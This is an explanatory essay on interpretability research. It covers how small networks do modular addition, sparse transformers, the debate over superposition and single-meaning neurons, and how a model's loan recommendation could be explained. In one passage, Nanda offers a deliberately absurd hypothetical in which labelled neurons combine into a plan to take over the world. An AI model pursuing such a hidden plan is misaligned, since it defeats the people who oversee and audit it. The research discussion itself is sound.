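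### How the researchers checked the explanation

Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation against the network's parameters and activations. The vectors for the input numbers consisted almost entirely of waves at six frequencies, each corresponding to one way of arranging the numbers on a circle. Later parts of the network made significant use of only five of these frequencies, and a formula built from those five accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores.

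For 433 of the 512 neurons in the feed-forward part, a simple formula based on a single circle accounted for more than 85% of the variation in activation. Replacing these neurons' activations with the formulas' values raised the network's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by only 3% and did not change its accuracy.

The strongest evidence came from deleting parts of the computation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores greatly increased the loss, but removing everything except the five reduced the loss by 70%. The explanation had therefore identified the parts of the computation the network depended on, and most of what it left out was noise that made the answers slightly worse.

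This is close to a whole-model explanation, because it covers every pair of numbers the network can receive. It also qualifies Søgaard's conclusion about size. The network was too large to understand by inspection, but what it had learned was regular enough to describe in a few lines of trigonometry. A large network cannot be explained only if no one can find a short and faithful description of it, and the number of parameters does not determine whether someone can.

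The researchers also used the explanation to study training. By measuring how much the network relied on the five circles at each stage, they found that it memorized its examples during the first 1,400 passes through the data. It then gradually built the circle method, but its performance on new pairs stayed poor. After about 9,400 passes it began to discard the memorized answers, and its performance on new pairs suddenly improved. Nanda and colleagues attribute the change to weight decay, a part of the training procedure that keeps parameters small and so favours the circle method, which needs smaller parameters.

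This history describes when the circle method appeared, but not why training produced these particular circles. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) calls it an open problem to explain how training produces such algorithms in as much detail as the algorithms themselves have been explained. Modular addition therefore supports Søgaard's view that a network can have one kind of opacity without the other.

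### Similar networks, different methods

Another network trained on the same task may use a different method. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add numbers and give the remainder after dividing the sum by 59. Some used the method Nanda and colleagues had found, which the paper calls the Clock. Others used a method the paper calls the Pizza.

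A Pizza network also places the numbers on a circle, but it takes the midpoint between them instead of adding their angles. On a 12-hour clock, 10 + 3 and 11 + 2 both give 1 o'clock, and the midpoints of both pairs lie in the same direction from the centre, 15° clockwise from 12. All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can find the answer by identifying that line.

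Unlike the Clock, this method cannot distinguish between pairs of opposite points on a single circle. The midpoint between 1 and 7 is the centre of the circle, and so is the midpoint between 2 and 8, although the answers are 8 and 10. Pizza networks compensate by using several circles. One of these networks had an accuracy of 91.4% with three circles, but 32.8% when restricted to one. With only one circle left, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the network's output scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

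Small design choices affected which method a network learned. Networks that relied heavily on attention tended to learn the Clock method, because attention can multiply two values together. Those that relied more on their other layers tended to learn the Pizza method. Both kinds of network reached perfect accuracy, so nobody could have told them apart by checking their answers.

Many of the networks did neither. By the researchers' strict measure, only 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task arranged the numbers in circles, and fewer than 12% of those with two to four layers did. Some arranged the numbers in lines or three-dimensional curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later work to analyze in detail. An explanation of one network therefore does not cover every network that solves the same task.

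The algorithms that networks learn may be more alike than these results suggest. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that a very different kind of network, which does modular addition with images, also represents its inputs as waves and combines them with trigonometric rules. If networks often converge on the same few ideas, researchers won't have to start from scratch with each network. They would still have to check which version a given network uses, since the Clock and the Pizza make different mistakes when damaged.

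### Small networks that nobody has fully explained

Modular addition may also be an unusually favourable case, because mathematicians already had a compact theory of it. In *AlgZoo* (2026), the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC) published a collection of much smaller networks that are harder to explain. They have between 8 and 1,408 parameters and perform simple algorithmic tasks. The largest one that ARC's researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters.

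ARC's standard for full understanding is demanding, and a network that fails to meet it may still be partly understood. These networks also don't clearly refute Søgaard's hypothesis that no small model is inference-opaque, since he might not count 1,408 parameters as small. But they make the hypothesis less plausible, because 1,408 parameters would fit on a few sheets of paper. The addition network had about 160 times as many parameters and a much more complete explanation, so size can't be the whole reason for the difference.

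ARC argues that the field has put too little effort into fully understanding slightly complex models and too much into partly understanding enormous ones. If researchers can't yet routinely explain networks with a few hundred parameters, they are unlikely to fully explain one with billions. But the small networks may still be explicable, since few people have tried to explain them.

### Transformers compiled from readable code

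Researchers can also make a transformer without training it. Tracr, a tool that Lindner and colleagues described in 2023, converts a program written in a simple language called RASP into transformer weights. For example, a programmer could write code that calculates, at each point in a text, what fraction of the tokens so far were the letter "x". The resulting transformer would use attention to average over those tokens, and the programmer would know what that step was for.

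*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) points out that a compiled transformer's weights are readable because of the compiler rather than because of training. A compiled network has layers, attention and neurons like any other transformer, so this architecture alone does not make a network opaque.

Compiled networks are much less useful as a guide to explaining language models. The programmer of a compiled network starts with an explanation of how it works, while interpretability researchers have to find one for a network that already exists. Engineers train language models because nobody knows how to write a program that holds a conversation as well as ChatGPT does. Even if someone could write one, it might be too long for anyone to understand.

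### Transformers trained to be readable

A more practical approach is to keep the training but change the kind of network it produces. In an ordinary, "dense" transformer, each neuron connects to many other parts of the network. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers in which most of these connections have a weight of zero, so they have no effect (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025).

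The models learned to predict Python code as usual, but after each training step the software kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. It kept all the weights at first, then gradually fewer. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. With so few connections, the network can't easily spread a computation across hundreds of neurons, so training tends to store each concept in fewer places.

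To test whether sparsity helped, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model had to choose between two ways of continuing some code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do the task well with every other part of the network frozen at its average activation. The circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

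One task was to close quoted text in Python, which accepts single or double quotation marks but requires the two ends to match. The complete circuit has 12 nodes (individual neurons or similar units) and 9 connections. Near the start of the network, one neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text, where that second signal determines which mark the model predicts.

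Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It estimates nesting depth by averaging, over all the tokens so far, a signal that is active on opening brackets. If this is right, it should make mistakes on long lists, because two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 100 tokens only 0.02. In tests with longer lists, the model did start closing nested lists with one bracket instead of two. Predicting this unexpected failure makes the explanation more convincing than if it only fitted behaviour already seen. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

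Gao and colleagues also found that when they made the network larger but kept the number of nonzero weights the same, it predicted code better and its circuits got smaller. Spreading the same number of connections over more neurons made the network easier to explain, which is further evidence that opacity depends on how densely the parts are connected as well as how many there are.

### The price of readability

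Making a model sparser without enlarging it made it worse at predicting code. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Better software may reduce the computing power needed, but they think sparse models are unlikely ever to be as efficient as dense ones. They conclude that it would be infeasible to use their method to explain a frontier model fully or to train a readable one from scratch.

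They therefore tried to explain an existing dense model by training a sparse model alongside it, with "bridges" that translate the activations of each model into those of the other. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to predict a single quotation mark after text that had opened with a double one. A similar experiment with colons had a weaker effect. Both experiments used a dense model with only four layers, and the researchers call the results preliminary.

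Another compromise is to make only some steps readable. *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models* (Yang, 2026) proposes models that pass through checkpoints expressed in terms people understand. Before issuing a refund, a customer-service model might have to output the amount so someone could inspect or change it. The network would remain opaque between checkpoints, so an auditor would see that the refund was $80 but might not learn why the model produced that amount. Yang acknowledges that most existing models of this type handle only narrow tasks.

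### What the rest of a sparse model does

Gao and colleagues worked out three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each, and picked tasks that looked simple. This leaves open whether the rest of the model is equally readable. To find out, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested individual weights from throughout the feed-forward layers, without choosing a task first.

For each weight, they set it to zero and recorded where in a large body of text the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote a short rule describing those places, such as "inside quoted text". To score the rule, the researchers switched the weight back on only where the rule applied and calculated

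recovery = 1 − (L_rule − L_normal) / (L_off − L_normal)

where L_normal is the loss of the intact model, L_off is the loss with the weight switched off everywhere, and L_rule is the loss with it on only where the rule applies. Suppose these are 2.00, 2.04 and 2.005. The recovery is 1 − 0.005/0.04, or 87.5%, so the rule has found most of the places where the weight matters. A rule had to recover at least 75%, while switching the weight on only where the rule did not apply could recover no more than 25%. The rule also had to apply to no more than half of the text, and had to keep working on text that the language model had not seen.

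| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable short rule |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on simple stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model | 0.4% |

The two story models give the fairest comparison, because they share an architecture and were trained on the same kind of text. Sparsity made a weight about six times as likely to have a reliable rule. But even in the most readable model, 85% of the nonzero weights failed the test for one. Some of these weights have almost no effect on the model, and others may make sense only as part of a group. Among weights with large effects in the sparse models, about a quarter passed. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it contributes, so even a weight that passes is not fully explained.

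Gradient descent produced both the addition network and the quotation-mark circuit, so it does not by itself make a network inexplicable. But these examples don't show that anyone can explain a frontier model, which performs vastly more tasks and was trained without a constraint to keep its connections few. Gao and colleagues are unsure whether their approach would work on much more capable models, which they say may perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

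## Whether networks mix unrelated concepts in the same neurons

Researchers train sparse models partly because they believe that neurons in ordinary networks mix unrelated concepts. The best-known example comes from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google developed in 2014. To find out what a neuron does, researchers usually collect the images that activate it most strongly and look for something they have in common. For one neuron, these images showed cat faces and the fronts of cars. An early description, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, also lists cat legs.

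In 2020 Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues presented a neuron that responds to both cats and cars as a clear case of polysemanticity, in which one neuron responds to unrelated things. Nobody could name a category that covers cats and cars but leaves out other animals and vehicles. Someone who saw only that the neuron was active would not know whether the picture contained a cat or a car.

They also published a circuit that seemed to show how such mixtures arise. A feature for cars appeared to spread into neurons that otherwise detected dogs. As Cammarata recounts in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), they thought the network was storing the car feature among the dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Researchers came to call this idea superposition.

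### Five features in two dimensions

According to the superposition hypothesis, a network that runs out of neurons can overlap features that rarely occur together. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied this in a network small enough to check by hand. The network takes a list of features, squeezes it into fewer numbers and tries to reconstruct the original list:

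h = Wx

x' = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here x lists how strongly each feature is present, from 0 to 1. Each column of W, a table of weights, is the direction in which the network stores one feature. Multiplying x by W adds up the directions of the features that are present. Multiplying the result by Wᵀ, the same table with its rows and columns swapped, measures how far that sum points along each feature's direction. The network then adds b, which has one number per feature, and ReLU replaces negative results with 0. Training changes W and b to bring x' as close as possible to x.

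Two dimensions have room for only two directions at right angles to each other. When all five features were present in every input, the network stored only the two most important ones. When each feature was missing from 90% of inputs, the network stored all five, in directions spaced evenly like the corners of a pentagon.

Suppose the features are dog, apple, heart, boat and chair, in that order around the pentagon, so that each is 72° from the next. If every direction has a length of about 1.2, a feature overlaps with itself by 1.447, with each of its two neighbours by 0.447, and with the other two features by −1.171. Setting each number in b to −0.447 then gives these results:

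| Features present | Dog | Apple | Heart | Boat | Chair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, before ReLU | 1 | 0 | −1.618 | −1.618 | 0 |
| Dog, after ReLU | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog and heart, before ReLU | −0.171 | 0.447 | −0.171 | −1.171 | −1.171 |
| Dog and heart, after ReLU | 0 | 0.447 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network reconstructs the dog perfectly when it is alone. When the dog and the heart are both present, the network loses both and produces a faint apple, because the apple's direction lies halfway between theirs. This kind of error is called interference, and Astral Codex Ten illustrates the risk with the same three words.

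Sparsity, meaning how rarely each feature is present, determines whether the risk is worth taking. If five features occur independently and always at full strength, at least two coincide in 81% of inputs when each is present half the time, but in only about 0.1% when each is present 1% of the time. At the 1% rate, a network that stored just two of the features would miss at least one of the other three in about 3% of inputs, so overlapping all five would cause far fewer errors.

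Larger networks could hold far more features if the features overlap. According to *What are polysemantic neurons?*, n neurons can hold only n features if each feature has its own neuron, but roughly exp(C × n) if features can overlap, where C depends on how much overlap is acceptable. If C were 0.01, 1,000 neurons could hold about 22,000 features, and 2,000 neurons about 485 million.

### What superposition would mean for reading neurons

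Suppose the two dimensions in the example are two neurons, and the dog's direction lies along the first. The first neuron then has an activation of 1.20 for a dog, 0.37 for an apple or a chair, and −0.97 for a heart or a boat. Someone who reads only this neuron cannot tell an apple from a chair. They also need the second neuron, whose activation is 1.14 for the apple and −1.14 for the chair. A person would therefore have to read combinations of neurons and know which combinations to look for.

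Which features activate each neuron is also arbitrary in this toy model. Rotating the whole pentagon by 20° would change both neurons' responses to every feature but leave the output the same, because the overlaps depend only on the angles between features. In the feed-forward part of a real network, each neuron applies a nonlinear function to its own input, so rotating the features would change the output. This makes training somewhat more likely to align features with neurons, but does not guarantee it.

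If superposition is common, researchers have to separate the concepts mixed in a network's neurons before they can study the network, usually with a sparse autoencoder. Gorton (2024) calls polysemantic neurons "a significant barrier" to the original work on circuits and applies sparse autoencoders to five early layers of InceptionV1, with dictionaries two to eight times as large as the layers. The neuron that responds to both cats and cars is in a later layer than these five.

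However, a polysemantic neuron does not prove that a network uses superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* warns that researchers often confuse the two. For example, a network could represent "dog" by activating two neurons together and "cat" by activating one and making the other negative. Both neurons would respond to both animals, but the network would not be using superposition, because it has only two features for two neurons. A 2023 report by Victor Lecomte and colleagues adds that neurons can become polysemantic incidentally during training, even when there are enough neurons for every feature.

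There is good evidence of superposition elsewhere in language models. The Decoder's *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably* reports that Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore studied the output layers of four families of models, with up to 70 billion parameters. These models have to represent tens of thousands of tokens in a few thousand dimensions. The vectors for different tokens overlapped, and the overlaps were inversely proportional to the model's width, as the theory predicts. This finding is about token vectors, so it does not establish whether individual neurons mix unrelated concepts.

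Many researchers had been pessimistic before the recent work on neurons. Olah suggested that much of what networks contain might be "effectively unobservable dark matter", according to Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*. Xataka's *El miedo a la IA nace de nuestra incapacidad* reports that in October 2024 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, said that for fundamental reasons he did not expect people ever to interpret what happens inside neural networks. He hoped instead for systems that reach their answers in interpretable steps.

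### The V-shaped neuron

In an essay published on 15 October 2026, Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, rejected the view he had helped to establish. He argues, as a working hypothesis, that researchers misread the famous examples of superposition and that people can already understand most neurons directly.

He looked again at the pictures of cats and cars for one thing the neuron might be detecting, and decided it was a V shape. A cat's face narrows to a point, and so does the front of a car seen from an angle. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that fox faces and V-shaped flames also activate the neuron, while rounded shapes push its activation in the opposite direction. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that pool tables activate it too, but a dobermann's face and a snail's shell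 do not.

These further examples are better evidence than the original pictures. If the neuron detected cats and cars, we would not expect it to respond to a pool table, but the corner of the table fits the V-shape explanation well. It is less obvious why a V-shape detector would respond to cat legs.

According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to say that the neuron does detect cats and cars, and that they share the V shape. This claim is weaker than saying the neuron detects V shapes instead of cats and cars, but it still contradicts the idea that the combination is arbitrary. He also found more than 100 other neurons in InceptionV1 that each detect a pose shared by different kinds of object, such as cars and dogs.

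Cammarata also reinterprets the circuit that connected cars with dog neurons. If those dog neurons also encoded the car, some later neuron would have to detect it from their combined activity. He says that none does, and that he knows of no published circuit with this structure. He now sees the connections as ordinary generalization, in which the network uses one feature to help build others.

Researchers had found almost no easily interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1. Cammarata blames problems with the architecture, which made the later layers learn badly, and interpretability tools that made those layers look even worse. He retrained the network with architectural improvements that other researchers had developed to help deep layers learn, keeping the model size and training data the same. He now considers 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret.

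He then trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader concepts rather than combining unrelated ones. A single neuron might respond to many kinds of car, while in larger networks separate neurons responded to specific kinds. This challenges superposition more directly than the V shape does, because a shortage of neurons is what should force a network to mix unrelated features.

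*Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* describes an earlier attempt to make neurons more readable. Replacing one function inside a language model increased the share of neurons for which a person could quickly find a clear hypothesis from 35% to 60%. But the change may also have made some features that were already hard to interpret even harder to find. Readable neurons in the new InceptionV1 would likewise not prove that their labels account for everything the network computes.

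### How one job can look like several

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining apparent mixing to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron first learns to detect one thing and then extends to related things. One neuron in a language model initially detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself". The full phrase doesn't contain "iy", so the finished neuron might seem to detect two unrelated things to someone who hadn't followed its training and seen how one led to the other.

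Superposition puts features in the same neuron because they rarely occur together and so rarely interfere, while recursive generalization does so because the network treats them as similar. People may find that similarity hard to recognize. Hyperdimensional describes a hypothetical neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, all of which Italy produces.

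Cammarata also suggests looking at what a neuron does, not only what activates it. In a passage that Hyperdimensional quotes, he compares neurons to "control flow", the parts of a computer program that determine which instructions run next. A neuron's function may be to let information through to one region of the network and block it from another. Ordinary language may have no name for that function, even if someone can describe it.

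In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger thezvi quotes Cammarata's five reasons why a neuron might look polysemantic: superposition, recursive generalization, bad tools, bad explanations and bad learning.

A neuron associated with the Titanic seemed to have some unrelated functions, but Cammarata found that it was often detecting that the word "boat" was about to come next. The tool used to study the neuron had missed this because it covered only the text before each activation. An explanation can also be wrong because the observer doesn't recognize the input. In a frontier language model, Cammarata found a neuron that responded mostly to "pr" but also to some Bengali text and to web addresses in Base64, an encoding that turns data into apparently meaningless letters and digits. When he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" words there too. His main example of bad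 learning is InceptionV1's later layers.

He concludes that calling a neuron polysemantic often means only that the observer has not yet found a good explanation. This is a reasonable caution for someone studying a puzzling neuron, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute. A determined person can find some connection between almost any two things, as the Italian example shows. The connection counts as evidence only if it also predicts what else will activate the neuron.

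### From 1.7% to 90%

The most widely quoted figures come from comparing Cammarata's new results with a project he started at OpenAI. In 2023, that project used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. GPT-4 read passages in which a neuron was strongly active and wrote a short description of what seemed to activate it. Using only this description, it then predicted the neuron's activation on each token of other passages. The researchers scored each description by how closely the predictions followed the real activations. On the most generous version of the test, about 5,200 neurons (1.7%) had a description that scored well.

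Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata has returned to GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools and estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have just one main meaning. Cammarata also gives preliminary estimates for neuron "poles" in Qwen3-32B, a much newer model.

| Model and date | What was measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | Neurons whose description predicted their activations well | 1.7% of all neurons |
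| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | Neurons with one main meaning | About 70% of 500 |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Neuron poles with one main job | Roughly 90% |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Neuron poles with two related jobs | About 7% |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Neuron poles not yet understood | About 2–4% |

A pole is the positive or negative end of a neuron's range. In many recent models, a neuron multiplies two numbers, one of which, the gate, controls how much of the other gets through. The result can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and each pole may respond to different text. Counting the poles separately makes sense if the network uses them differently. But a neuron with one job at each pole then counts as two poles with one job each, rather than as one neuron with two jobs.

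The comparison between 1.7% and 90% therefore changes the model, the unit and the test. The two GPT-2 XL figures are easier to compare because they describe the same network. With a sample of 500, chance would normally move a result of 70% by only about 4 percentage points either way. But the 2023 test measured whether a description could predict activations, while the new figure is a judgement about whether the activations have one main meaning. A neuron could have a single meaning that GPT-4 failed to describe in 2023, or a main meaning that fits its strongest activations but predicts the rest badly.

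Whether a neuron seems to mix unrelated concepts depends heavily on how much weight its weak activations are given. Cammarata describes a neuron that responds most strongly to Donald Trump and more weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with him. Whether these count as one concept depends on how broadly the concept is defined. In the small sets of neurons he has examined more closely, about 97% were not arbitrary mixtures when he considered only strong activations.

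### What other researchers made of it

An anonymous OpenAI employee who posts as roon wrote that the work might be remembered as "a major moment in scientific history", but many interpretability researchers were more restrained. thezvi quotes a post that lists Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on sparse transformers, among those who thought the essay was merely "fine".

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", IBTimes UK reports. He thought that Cammarata defined single-meaning neurons too loosely, and that several of the essay's examples still looked polysemantic. Cammarata had already acknowledged in the essay that the percentages depend on thresholds, and said he kept a rough figure because early reviewers wanted one. He thinks the reason things share a neuron matters much more than exactly where one concept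 ends and another begins. That doesn't fully answer Nanda, because someone still has to judge whether the things are related, and a loose standard would make recursive generalization look more common than it is.

Nanda's other objection is that even a correctly labelled neuron may do things its label doesn't describe. In a deliberately absurd example reported by Hindustan Times, he suggests that a neuron that recognizes pointed objects might combine with a neuron for socks to form part of a plan to take over the world. Knowing what a neuron usually does doesn't rule out other functions, and people who worry about dangerous behaviour are most interested in those exceptions.

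Cammarata hopes that such gaps will shrink as researchers label more of the network. In passages that thezvi quotes, he compares the process to a jigsaw puzzle or crossword, where each solved piece limits what its neighbours could be. He argues that understanding a whole network may be easier than searching for a single concept such as deception, which probably consists of many smaller parts. Labelling more neurons could expose wrong labels. For example, a label for pointed objects would look suspicious if the neuron's output went mainly to neurons that respond to socks. But it might not reveal a rare combination, because each neuron in that combination could have a good label.

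Jacob Hilton of ARC objected that researchers also have to connect neurons into circuits. In the baseball example, suppose every neuron has a correct label, and the neurons for sport, for equipment and for the word "a" are all active. These labels would not explain why "glove" scored higher than "ball", because that depends on how each neuron affects the others. Cammarata's project includes circuits, so the two share an eventual goal but disagree about how much labelling neurons achieves.

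Christopher Potts, who is optimistic about interpretability, objected that the essay lacked a rigorous evaluation. When he and others responded, Goodfire had not yet released the technical paper that Cammarata had promised.

### The technical paper

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, was published on 10 November 2026. They tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a language model with about 35 billion parameters, so the essay's claim that models with trillions of parameters are similar remains mostly open.

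They first asked how much of a neuron's activity needs to be explained. Each time the model processed text, they set the weakest 92.2% of its neuron activations to zero. Its loss increased by only 2.9%, so the model depended mainly on the strongest activations. This supports Cammarata's decision to focus on them. But the loss is an average over a lot of text, so removing a weak activation that mattered only in very rare situations would barely change it. The test therefore does little to resolve Nanda's worry about completeness.

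Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons activated a neuron and which later neurons used its output, instead of judging whether the texts that activated it had similar meanings. They grouped the cases in which the neuron did the same job, and called each group a mode. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. One neuron, for example, had a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes. This method partly addresses Hilton's objection, because it describes a neuron by its place in a circuit. It also makes the definition of a job depend less on whether two texts look alike to a person.

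The researchers also had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them. Given only a description, another model could tell text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text makes this test fairly easy. The description "Colorado" would pass even if the neuron responded equally to Utah, because few random passages mention either state.

A harder test used the descriptions to simulate a neuron's activation on each token. Switching a neuron off damages the model's predictions, and replacing its activations with the simulated ones should repair some of that damage. The simulations repaired 73% of the repairable damage, but only in text where the neuron was strongly active. The agents could also use the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is strong evidence for the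 descriptions, because a vague or accidental description would be a poor guide to writing such text.

These results weaken Potts's criticism, though they come from the company whose claim they support. Tigges and colleagues also acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. They claim that a neuron's important activations serve a few functions that people can describe, which is weaker than saying that every neuron means one thing.

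### A test of what neurons add

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked instead at what neurons contribute to a model's output. An active neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the information passing through the model. The activation can change the vector's size or reverse it, but can't otherwise change its direction.

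One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was active for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking program and one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases, the neuron was adding "John", because the program is called John the Ripper and the fourth Gospel is attributed to John. An automated description of what activated the neuron did not mention the name.

Shone and Dunlap, who work outside Goodfire, found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is evidence that neurons' outputs do not often mix concepts arbitrarily. It does not confirm the 90% figure for Qwen3-32B, because Shone and Dunlap measured outputs in individual cases, while Cammarata classified the poles of neurons.

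They also examined how models recall facts. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, so knowing one of these neurons would not explain the answer. However, the neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. A fact can therefore be spread across a network without being mixed with unrelated concepts, unlike the car, which appeared to be mixed in among the dog neurons.

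In a companion article, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether readable neurons were useful. The neurons detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons were about as good as trained methods at steering a model's behaviour. This suggests that the neurons' labels describe something real, although a neuron can be a useful detector even if it also responds to unrelated concepts.

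### What would decide between the two accounts

The two accounts make different predictions about networks with too few neurons. If superposition is right, shrinking a network should make its neurons combine more unrelated features that rarely occur together. If Cammarata is right, the neurons should cover broader groups of related things, as he reports for InceptionV1. Repeating that experiment with language models would be a strong test, provided that the people or programs judging the neurons did not know the size of each neuron's network. The judges should also see some artificial neurons, made by combining examples from two neurons chosen at random. If they found a common theme in many of these, finding one in a real neuron would be weak evidence that its features are related.

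Another test would be to train the same network several times. Cammarata points out that under superposition a network could combine features in many almost equally good ways. Which features share a neuron should therefore depend largely on chance, though features that rarely occur together should be more likely to share one. Under recursive generalization, neurons might branch in different directions each time, but the features that share a neuron should always be more closely related than they would be by chance. Researchers would need to measure relatedness before looking at the neurons, because otherwise they could invent a connection afterwards.

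The most direct evidence for superposition would be a circuit like the one Olah and Cammarata thought they had found. A feature would be spread across neurons with unrelated functions, and later neurons would recover it from that particular combination. Changing the combination should change what the later neurons do, while leaving the unrelated functions mostly intact. Several such circuits in modern language models would refute the claim that networks do not need untangling. A failure to find any would be weaker evidence for that claim, because nobody has searched more than a small part of a large model.

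The answer may differ between parts of the same model. The overlap that Liu, Liu and Gore measured between token vectors could occur even if each neuron has one main function, because many neurons add their outputs to the same limited space. A researcher could then interpret the neurons directly but would still have to deal with overlap in the vectors that pass between layers.

Neither account makes the mixing of concepts a fundamental barrier by itself. If superposition is common, the features still exist and a suitable method could separate them, though there might be too many for anyone to read. If Cammarata is right, researchers can study the neurons directly, but GPT-2 XL has 307,200 of them and frontier models have millions.

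## What counts as a satisfying explanation of one decision

Even if researchers correctly labelled every neuron in a model, they would still have to decide how to explain a particular answer. A list of millions of active neurons might be accurate, but few people would accept it as an explanation. People need different explanations depending on why they are asking, and one that suits an engineer may be useless to a customer. Some of the standards people apply to explanations also conflict, so even better tools would not produce one that is best by every standard.

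### A loan application

Suppose Clara applies to a bank for a loan of €8,000. She earns €2,400 a month from a job she started three months ago. She pays €900 a month towards other debts and has never missed a payment. A language model reads her form, including her postcode, and recommends "Refuse" or "Approve" to a loan officer. The software always picks the more probable word.

The case is invented, so its model can be much simpler than a real one. Three features affect the recommendation:

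| Feature | What activates it | Effect on the lead of "Refuse" over "Approve" |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy debt burden | Debt payments above 30% of income | +1.5 |
| Unstable circumstances | A new job or certain postcodes | +2.0 |
| Reliable payer | No missed payments | −2.1 |

All three features are active for Clara. Their effects add up to 1.4, which the softmax function converts into a probability of about 80% for "Refuse" and 20% for "Approve". Clara's new job and her postcode would each activate the second feature alone, and together they have no more effect on it than either one.

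The bank could explain the recommendation in at least four ways:

- **The full arithmetic.** The bank gives Clara every multiplication and addition. If the model has 8 billion parameters and her form is 500 tokens long, there are roughly 8 trillion of them. Reading one per second would take her about 250,000 years.
- **A ranking of the words on the form.** Software deletes one entry at a time and records how the lead changes. Deleting the payment record raises it by 2.1, and deleting the debts lowers it by 1.5. Deleting only the job or only the postcode changes nothing.
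- **A causal chain of features.** Clara's debts activated the feature for a heavy debt burden, and her new job activated the one for unstable circumstances. Together they outweighed her good payment record.
- **A counterfactual.** If Clara had paid €700 a month towards her debts instead of €900, the model would have recommended approval.

Everything in these four explanations is true, but only the full arithmetic shows that the postcode played a part.

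### Whether the explanation describes what happened

The strict kind of faithfulness, in which the steps of an explanation match the steps inside the network, comes from causal-mechanical accounts of explanation. On these accounts, explaining an event means tracing every step of the process that produced it. Other kinds of explanation can be true without describing what happened when the model processed Clara's form. The bank could tell her that the model refuses most applicants with new jobs, which is a statistical pattern, or that the model's purpose is to protect the bank from losses.

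To test the causal chain, a researcher has to show that its features exist. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* adopts three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. For the debt feature, the activations must carry information about how heavy an applicant's debts are. Removing that information must make the model worse at its task. Inserting the same pattern while the model processes the form of someone without debts must be able to make it treat that person as indebted. A correlation between some neurons and debt would meet only the first condition.

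An explanation can be faithful in everything it includes and still leave out something important. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, describe a test of completeness for circuits. It compares a proposed circuit C with the whole model M after removing the same set of parts, K, from both:

incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

F measures task performance, which here can be the lead of "Refuse" over "Approve". The difference should be small no matter which parts of the circuit the researcher removes.

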